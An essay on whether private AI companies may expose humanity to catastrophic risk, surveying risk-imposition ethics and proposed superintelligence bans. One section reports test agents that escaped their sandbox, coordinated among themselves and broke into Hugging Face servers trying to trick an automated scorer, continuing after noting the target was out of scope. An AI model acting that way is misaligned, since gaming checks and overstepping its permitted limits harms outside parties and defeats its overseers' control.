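# Whether a private company may put all of humanity at catastrophic risk, and how a ban on doing so could be enforced

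## What the question is and why it is now a practical one

Whether a private company may expose all of humanity to the risk of catastrophe is a question of ethics and of law. It has become a practical question because people who build the most capable AI systems say that their work carries such a risk, and because their companies largely decide whether to continue. A decision from April 2026, with smaller stakes, illustrates this. Anthropic had built a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Mythos could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that if everyone had the model, those skills would help attackers as well as defenders, so it kept the model off the general market and chose for itself who would get it.

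Anthropic's page on the scheme, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic noted in the system card that its voluntary safety policy did not call for the restriction. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the process, which included a briefing for the government, as public-spirited.

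The decision may well have been a good one, but whether the right party made it is a separate question, and the following weeks showed why that matters. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Then in June, two months after the first announcement, Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale as Fable 5. Its safeguards pass risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The same company had thus decided both that its model was too dangerous for the public and, later, that its own safeguards were good enough.

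### Terms

People feared that Mythos would lead to a wave of computer break-ins, which would be far less serious than the end of humanity, and Anthropic itself rated the model's catastrophic risk as low. "Catastrophic risk" means a chance of very large harm, but the harms it covers vary greatly in size. Anthropic's safety policy uses the term for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. For regulatory purposes, the company uses a definition that includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in financial damage. Laws often set their threshold near that level. The moral debate is mostly about human extinction or disempowerment, meaning that people permanently lose control over their own future. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, more than a hundred million times the 50-death threshold, and an argument that works for one of these harms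 may not work for the other.

To impose a risk is to expose other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who speeds through a red light and hits nobody has still imposed a risk.

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field and that these companies have not yet built. Researchers worry most about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. If each generation speeds up the next, the people in charge may no longer understand what they are supervising. They would then depend on alignment, the still unfinished work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

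The principle in dispute is that no private company may, on its own authority, expose all of humanity to catastrophic risk. Many people would agree with this principle, but they would not all interpret it the same way.

### Three readings of the principle

Some people who say a private company may not put humanity at catastrophic risk mean that nobody may, including governments. A complete ban fits that view. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3, 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would outlaw all development of superintelligence, with no exception for licensed work. Companies that violated it would be dissolved, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

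Others object to the lack of permission. They hold that a private party may not take the risk unless a public authority has agreed to it. They want something like a permit office, and the United States improvised one in June 2026. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic shut off both models worldwide. Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary wrote that Mythos 5 could go back to "certain trusted partners". It was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the officials, which is a weakness of the episode as a model for public authorisation because a permit is only as good as the standard for granting it. The episode also doesn't show how officials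 would judge a risk to all of humanity, because they were looking at national security and computer break-ins.

A third group objects to any single party, company or state, deciding alone. If the US government approves a risk that also falls on people in Lagos and Jakarta, it imposes that risk without their say, just as the company would have done to Americans. On this view, the remedy has to be international. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British politician Keir Starmer, called for a new multinational treaty on AI in September 2026, the radio station Gaydio reported.

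A hypothetical case shows how the three positions differ. Suppose the US government, after a full public review, licensed a company to train a system with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Someone who wants public authorisation would have it, and could object only that the government judged badly. Someone who wants shared decisions would say that one country had no standing to grant the licence. Someone who wants a ban would object no matter who granted it.

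People shift between these positions. Sanders defended his ban by saying that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". Taken literally, that is a claim about who should decide, and it would allow those people to decide in favour of superintelligence.

### What the developers' numbers refer to

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave no date and did not define the bad outcome, which may include less than the destruction of humanity. Some people count only extinction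 as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). It would therefore be a mistake to quote Amodei as giving a 25% chance of human extinction. His two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future and suggests a rough judgement more than a calculation.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company, was more exact. In September 2026 he wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low, and that his worry is superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself. His estimate is compatible with Anthropic's low rating for Mythos, because the rating concerned one existing model and his estimate concerns future ones.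 Anthropic had made a similar distinction in the system card, saying it was "alarming" that the world seemed on course for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Others in the field have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, puts it at up to 20%. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about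 losing control of advanced AI. Prominent dissenters include Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, who regards every such figure as a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

LeCun is right that nobody has measured this risk. There are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and someone at a laboratory who says "10%" may mean only that they don't know. The estimates still matter to the question of principle, even if they are inaccurate, because someone who believes an action has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and takes it anyway, owes a justification strong enough for that risk.

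### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced his resignation on X, writing that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon believed OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

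According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon, who had been doing the work himself, thought Anthropic's safety work was too weak for the pressure it is under. He also thought companies should not decide on their own to develop such systems, which is the principle at issue here. He did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct or call its safety work a sham. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead, but that he feared what pressure would do later.

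Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of the messages were marketing, as both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That seems a poor explanation for Coxon, who left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, although he still holds a stake in OpenAI. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for people who stayed, such as Hubinger, though saying that one's employer has no plan for controlling its future product would be an unusual way to promote it. Staff were also uneasy before the resignation. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately.

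### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reacting to the results. There are two detailed accounts of the incident, both from August 26. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a scientist from the research group Redwood Research.

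OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. It had intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. Many of them faced tasks that may have had no solution; no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal system, and from there they reached the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for information on how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Some noted in their written reasoning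 that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, but continued anyway. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this helped them cheat, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of its significance. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later.

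Neither account describes catastrophic harm, and the aim was only to cheat on a test. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot". It harmed a company that had not consented. OpenAI also never meant to release the model mainly responsible, so a rule about releases, which were the only issue with Mythos, would not have covered it. If the danger can arise during training and testing, an effective rule has to cover those stages too.

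OpenAI set some of the terms on which outsiders got their information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and worked for six days on the company's premises, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their text. They reported that, beyond the removals they marked, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and delayed some training. On August 28, two days after the reports appeared, it began training a new model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

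### The main views and where they part

Five views on the principle compete:

- A company may not risk people's lives without their consent.
- Nobody should take this risk, and a government has no more right to it than a company.
- A careful company may proceed, because others will build the same systems with less care.
- The benefits of advanced AI can be great enough to justify some risk.
- A government with a veto over AI would be a greater danger than the companies.

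Their holders disagree about facts as well as values, chiefly on these points:

- how small the risk would have to be, and whether the developer must prove safety or the critic must prove danger;
- who, if anyone, could accept the risk on everyone's behalf;
- whether companies in a race can be relied on to stop themselves;
- which means of enforcement would work if they cannot, from permits and stop orders to lawsuits, insurance, treaties and public ownership.

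## The view that no company may risk people's lives without their consent

Everyone agrees that a taxi driver may not risk passengers' lives without their consent, and people who hold this view apply the same rule to AI companies. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi as a canal bridge begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers say no, and a driver who jumped anyway would wrong them even if the car landed safely.

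Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. Humanity survived the release soon afterwards, but this doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, since the passengers would also survive 99 jumps in 100. Häggström admits that nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, and that both the possible gain and the possible loss are far larger. The driver also asked first, whereas Altman asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks these differences put Altman under a stricter duty than the driver. The missing permission does seem to make the duty stricter, but the effect of the larger stakes is less clear. A passenger risks death to save five minutes, while a person exposed to AI might gain a cure for a fatal disease, so the AI gamble may be the better offer for each person.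 The taxi case is therefore good evidence that a risk-taker has to ask, but weaker evidence that people would refuse the AI gamble.

### The argument in steps

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Each person has a claim that others not expose them to a serious risk of death.
2. Only the person's consent, or strong evidence of a benefit that clearly outweighs the risk, can override that claim.
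3. Frontier developers expose everyone alive to a serious risk of death by working towards superintelligence.
4. Almost none of those people have consented.
5. The developers have no strong evidence that the benefits clearly outweigh the risk.
6. So the developers may not go on with that work.

A critic has to reject one of the premises, and hardly anyone would claim that people have consented. The premise that the risk is serious rests on estimates such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, which covers the whole field rather than the risk that one company adds.

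The standard of evidence in premises 2 and 5 comes from *Principles for the AGI Race*, in which Saunders draws on the three years he spent on OpenAI's alignment teams. He would forbid any action that imposes significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He wants the case for such an action to count harms to the rest of society, examine risks as rigorously as benefits, and go to independent reviewers. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because the calculation could be wrong. Benefits ten times as large might be enough, if the people calculating were confident that they had not made a tenfold error.

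Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it impossible for AI. Solid theory ranks second, like the theory physicists used before the first nuclear test to calculate that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He doubts that AI researchers will have that either. A safety case, which is an argument that dangerous behaviour cannot happen, ranks third, provided that scientists broadly accept it and tests support it. A system that has behaved dangerously, and whose makers have patched the fault without understanding it, ranks much lower. He considers that unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, since nobody knows how many similar faults remain. By this ranking, a company without a plan for aligning superintelligence cannot yet have met the standard for building it.

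Saunders's principle is weaker than a demand for consent, because a company with overwhelming evidence could satisfy it even if nobody had consented. But he separately asks for the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow.

### Why a risk can wrong someone it does not hurt

One objection to premise 1 is that a risk that comes to nothing does not hurt the person exposed to it. Smith (2024) gives the usual reply in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. Suppose that a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. The stranger suffers no injury or fear. Yet no amount of fun for the man could justify the act, a bystander could use force to stop it, and a court could punish it. Those are typical signs that somebody has infringed a right. The simplest explanation, which McCarthy (1997) defends in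 *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, is that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them.

Some philosophers doubt that the risk itself is a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) summarises an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose that a toxin in a factory makes a quarter of the men there ill. Each man either has the bodily traits that let the toxin work or lacks them, so "25%" describes the group and makes no difference to what happens to any one man. Perry still thinks that imposing such a risk can infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their lives as well as in staying alive. John Oberdiek, also a legal philosopher, thinks the wrong lies in a loss of autonomy. Someone who has to cross a field full of traps has fewer safe paths, even if they miss every trap. These writers disagree about what a risk is, but they all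 accept that imposing one can wrong a person, which is enough for the argument about AI.

### The paralysis problem

The main objection is that such a right would forbid almost everything. In Smith's example, a man makes toast, and there is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster starts a fire that kills his neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against every risk of death, and nobody may infringe a right, the man may not make toast without the neighbour's permission. To drive or turn on a gas stove, he would likewise need permission from everyone the act could conceivably hurt. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a famous defence of individual rights, thought it a serious difficulty for theories like his own and could not easily see a solution.

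Häggström's own remarks suggest that opponents of the AI companies can't avoid the problem by claiming a right only against global catastrophe, which would still allow toasters. He points out that crossing a street carries some tiny chance of setting off a catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. An absolute right against any risk of extinction would therefore forbid ordinary acts such as crossing a street. The right needs a limit, and philosophers have mainly tried two, a threshold of risk and a duty to compensate.

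### A threshold

On the first proposal, people have a right only against high risks, so making toast falls below the threshold and Russian roulette above it. But suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and a man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, with a bullet in one of its six chambers. If he fires it once at a sleeping stranger, the risk is one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, yet he seems to have infringed the stranger's rights much as an ordinary roulette player would.

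McCarthy objects that a threshold for each person's risk ignores how many people are at risk. If a man dumps a poisonous chemical in a pond, his one neighbour faces a one-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river instead, a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold for infringing someone's rights lies between those two figures, only dumping the chemical in the pond infringes anyone's rights. Yet pouring it into the river is far worse, because there is about a 63% chance that at least one person dies, if the risks are independent.

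How much this matters for extinction depends on the size of the risk. A 10% chance of death is far above any line that would protect drivers and people who make toast, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate can admit the paralysis problem and still condemn the gamble. The threshold works badly for someone who thinks the danger is much smaller. If a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person's risk is below the line, as at the river. Häggström calculates that the expected number of deaths is 8,000, though he distrusts such arithmetic when it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A limit on one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others would die too. Small risks also add up. Ten projects, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity, would together have a chance of nearly 10%. Where to draw the line for extinction is a separate question, which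 Häggström discusses in terms of a person's "Faust parameter".

Smith keeps the threshold but applies it to how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If a man's toaster kills his neighbour, something else must have gone wrong, such as faulty wiring and a failure to raise the alarm. A death from Russian roulette needs no special explanation, however many revolvers there were.

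Smith does not discuss AI, but his test could be useful there because it does not require a probability. Häggström thinks a superintelligence may well acquire aims of its own unless its makers have solved alignment. If he is right, its killing people would be like the bullet in the chamber, because no further fault would be needed to explain it. Someone who believes that disaster would take a long series of unlikely failures would compare it to the toaster instead. The two sides would then argue more about how such systems behave, which researchers can study, and less about a probability that nobody can measure.

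### A duty to compensate

The other proposal is to let people impose risks but make them pay compensation. McCarthy argues that rights are not absolute. Someone who will die without a certain drug may take a little from an absent neighbour's large supply, because the good this does greatly outweighs the burden on the neighbour. The neighbour's right explains why the taker still owes compensation. A greater burden takes a greater good to justify it. The pleasure of a Sunday drive is enough to justify a one-in-a-million risk to a man who lives beside the road. In normal circumstances, nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

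Smith objects that this devalues rights, since a right that gives way to a wish for toast cannot be worth much. The objection seems fair for risks as small as those of making toast, but it doesn't help defend a 10% risk of death, which is at the other end of McCarthy's scale.

McCarthy considers whether a risk-taker should pay everyone exposed to a risk, whether or not harm follows, or pay only those who are harmed, but in full. He prefers the second option for most risks. It is much cheaper to run, and nobody has to know the probability of harm, because a person with a reliable guarantee of full compensation is no worse off if the harm occurs. Nozick had already identified a problem with such schemes, even for ordinary harms. People who know that others may harm them if they pay compensation live in fear, and paying only the victims does not compensate everyone else for that fear.

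A guarantee of compensation is worthless if humanity goes extinct, because no victims, heirs, courts or company would remain. People know this in advance, so the promise cannot make the risk acceptable to them. This objection applies much less to an accident that kills 50 people. Money cannot bring them back either, but their families survive and a court can make the company support them.

The remaining option is to pay people in advance for the risk. If each life were valued at only $1 million, a 10% risk of death would require paying $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, several times the world's annual economic output. Even a company that could afford this would be imposing a price that nobody was free to refuse, whereas a stunt performer who takes money for a dangerous jump has at least accepted the offer.

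McCarthy excuses risk-takers from asking for consent when asking would be unduly difficult, for instance when very many people each bear a very small risk, but only if the good already outweighs the burden. If it does not, they need actual consent, however hard it is to get. On this view, a company that cannot ask eight billion people would still have to show that the good outweighs the burden. Häggström concedes that giving every individual a veto would stop all large projects, so he looks to collective consent through elections.

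### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, offers a different explanation of why driving is acceptable. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a presumption that nobody may expose a person to risk, but this presumption gives way if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Driving meets this condition because drivers endanger one another, nearly everyone gains from having roads, and the same rules apply to all. Steigleder argues that people also have a right to act in ways that carry some risk for others, since a general ban on such acts would leave them little freedom in how they live. Unlike a ban on driving, which would restrict almost everybody, a ban on training superintelligence would directly restrict a few companies.

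Frontier AI currently fails Hansson's test. Extinction would kill everyone, so the danger is shared equally, but the rest of the arrangement is unfair. A nurse in Lagos bears the risk without imposing a comparable one on OpenAI's shareholders, has no part in making the rules, and has no assurance of sharing in the gains. A defender of the companies would say that new medicines and economic growth will reach Lagos too. They may, but Hansson's criterion requires an arrangement that secures those benefits for her, and so far the companies can offer her only the hope of receiving them.

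### Whether each person could accept the gamble

Contractualists also ask whether a risk is justifiable to each person who bears it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as treating people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism* that in T. M. Scanlon's version, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a million people's headaches do not add up to one person's death. The best principle is the one that leaves the strongest single objection as weak as possible.

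Contractualists disagree about when to judge people's objections to a principle. The ex ante ("beforehand") view considers the prospect each person faces, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death counts for a thousandth of a death. On the ex post ("afterwards") view, people object to what the principle has done to them, and a death counts in full.

Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante form, devised a case in which the ex ante and ex post forms favour different choices. A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The risky vaccine has an independent 999 in 1,000 chance of protecting each child completely, and any child it fails to protect dies. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The ex ante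 form favours the risky vaccine because its expected value for every child is 9.99, compared with 8 for the safe one. The ex post form favours the safe vaccine because no child given it loses more than 2, whereas about a thousand children given the risky one would die, each losing 8 compared with the safe vaccine.

Frick defends his choice by asking what would be best for a single child, Clara. The risky vaccine would be best for her, and for every other child. His opponents reply that some child is virtually certain to die, and that not knowing the child's name should not weaken the complaint. They also point to rules that nobody should accept, such as one that lets doctors seize a few people at random for painful experiments. Judged beforehand, most people would gain from this rule, because the research would probably help them and the doctors would probably take somebody else. Frick answers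 that every step has to be justifiable to each person when it happens, and experimenting on a captive is not. The matter remains open. *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018) reports that the philosopher Sune Holm finds an unsupported assumption in Frick's argument and considers the ex post form still viable.

The case is more like extinction if the risky vaccine comes in a single batch, which has a 999-in-1,000 chance of protecting all the children and otherwise fails for all of them. Each child's prospect beforehand is still 9.99, so the ex ante form still favours the vaccine. The ex post form's reason for refusing it no longer applies, because it is no longer certain that any child will die. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, who defends the ex post form, has suggested discounting complaints by their probability in such cases, which makes the two forms agree. A contractualist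 who refused to discount would have to forbid any act that might kill someone, and the paralysis problem would return. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) argues that what people owe to the victims of useful but risky activities depends on which form one accepts, but nobody would be left to owe anything after extinction.

If everyone would be a victim, then, nobody can complain that others survived at their expense. They can still object if the gamble is bad for them, which depends on their situation. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises everyone to 10 on Rüger's scale, so that the gamble is worth 9 to each person. A healthy woman at 9.5 would lose 0.5 and could object. A dying man at 2 would gain 7, so his objection to stopping would be much stronger than her objection to going ahead. Contractualists go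 by the strongest individual objection, so it seems they would have to side with him.

This result is awkward for anyone who expects contractualism to protect people from AI companies. One reply is that nobody has shown that his cure depends on taking this risk now. Another is that people can object to having no control over their own lives, regardless of how it affects their well-being, and Scanlon allows such objections. Both replies seem reasonable, but the size of the risk alone doesn't establish them. They also need an argument about the facts or about authority.

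Contractualists also have trouble saying what is special about extinction. They do not add objections together, so the objection to a 10% risk to eight billion people is no stronger than the objection to a 10% risk to one person. People who will never be born cannot object at all. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran finds a general conflict between such doubts about adding up claims and longtermism, the view that the very large number of possible future people gives us strong reasons to act for their sake. Someone who thinks everyone's death is much worse than one person's needs a reason from outside contractualism.

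### What counts against a company in particular

Most of this reasoning applies to anyone, not only to companies. A government laboratory that took a 10% risk of killing everyone would endanger the same people as a company taking that risk, and it could not compensate any of them afterwards. It would need their consent, or evidence as strong as a company would need.

The objections to companies in particular concern who judges that evidence. The owners of a successful developer would become extremely rich, while nearly everyone who would die in a failure is an outsider. Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest involved in these decisions. He also distrusts the judgement of people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, even if money does not sway them. His account of OpenAI supports this. The first draft of its safety framework did not say whether the company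 would release a system in its own "Critical" category, which included systems that could endanger all of humanity, and a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then promised not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, but the chief executive remained the main judge of whether it had done so and could overrule the company's safety advisers. Departing employees also faced agreements under which they could lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public, but while they lasted, outsiders could not count on former staff to expose a weak safety case.

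The guest commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) adds that many people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, and might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs. This is a polemical description of a varied group. Still, a company's sincere belief that the benefits are worth the risk may depend on moral views that most of the people exposed do not share, so it cannot replace a justification they could accept.

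A company could remedy some of these faults by publishing its evidence and giving independent reviewers the power to stop it. Its critics would then have to rely on the argument that people all over the world have not consented, and a single government does not have their consent either.

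## The view that nobody, public or private, should take this risk

Some opponents of superintelligence would object to a company building it even with independent reviewers and a government licence. They think the danger comes from the system itself, so it is the same whoever owns or approves it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued this in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion. Even the deadliest nuclear weapon does nothing until a person decides to use it, and countries have built their security arrangements on that assumption. Miotti argues that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower the security forces of any country, including the one that built it.

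### Why a licence would not remove the danger

A licensing authority can make an activity safer if applicants know how to meet its conditions. Miotti thinks no developer of superintelligence could meet them. Engineers grow an AI system from huge amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot explain most of what results. According to Miotti, Amodei has estimated that people understand about 3% of it. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the British MP Alex Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control. If he is right, a licensing authority would have to either require proof of control and refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, or license systems that nobody knows how to control.

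This is a good argument against granting a licence today, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports it. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because researchers might one day solve the problem. Miotti replies that even then, nothing would stop a different company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. That is a reason to keep unlicensed development illegal, but not to refuse a licence to a developer who has the solution and uses it, so a permanent ban needs a further argument.

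Miotti also rejects the slowdown that several heads of AI companies have called for. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) claims that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. That goes too far, because extra years would help if alignment researchers used them well, though they would only postpone the danger if the research kept falling behind.

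### Why one company's withdrawal would not help

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states their position. In an online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they expect that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist, and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. If OpenAI closed anyway, they expect that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek or somebody else would build the same thing.

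Yudkowsky and Soares advise governments against any plan that needs the agreement of an AI company's chief executive. They say governments should consult people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign programmes, and should give the companies no veto over a shutdown. They add that most heads of AI companies strike them as too dishonest to make deals with. They base this partly on private dealings that outsiders cannot check, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because an honest executive would face the same competition.

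Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same distrust between rivals that Coxon described at Anthropic, but conclude that governments have to stop all the companies at once.

### Who supports a ban

An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included leading AI scientists, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This range of signatories shows that support for a ban crosses party lines, but it is little evidence of the size of the risk, on which Bannon and Rice have no special knowledge.

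Some people who work for the companies agree with them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the American bill because he thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that people should not take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. The Los Angeles Times reported both statements in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

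### The American bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and presented the full bill on September 23. The bill would prohibit anyone from building or deploying a superintelligence, which it defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

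The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

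In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. They compare the 20-year maximum prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and call the forced dissolution of companies the "corporate death penalty".

The bill thus combines a ban with a licensing system. No charter would be available for superintelligence, but officials would still have to decide whether a proposed system qualified as superintelligence. The ban would therefore still need a competent regulator, and an official who misjudged a system could allow the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

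The bill had poor prospects when it appeared. Republicans controlled Congress, and the day before, Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He also wanted government documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general rather than what Sanders wants to ban.

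### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

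The draft makes it a crime to work towards such a system intentionally or recklessly. Someone who does so intentionally cannot plead that they meant to produce benefits or were following a voluntary safety code. To catch dangerous work early, the draft also lists "precursor" skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work has materially improved one of these skills, the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence. The draft bans automating AI research outright, which would block recursive self-improvement.

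Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the model destroyed. The ban "binds the Crown", so it would apply to government laboratories too. That clause fits the idea that nobody may take the risk better than the American summary does. The summary forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence but doesn't mention the government's own laboratories.

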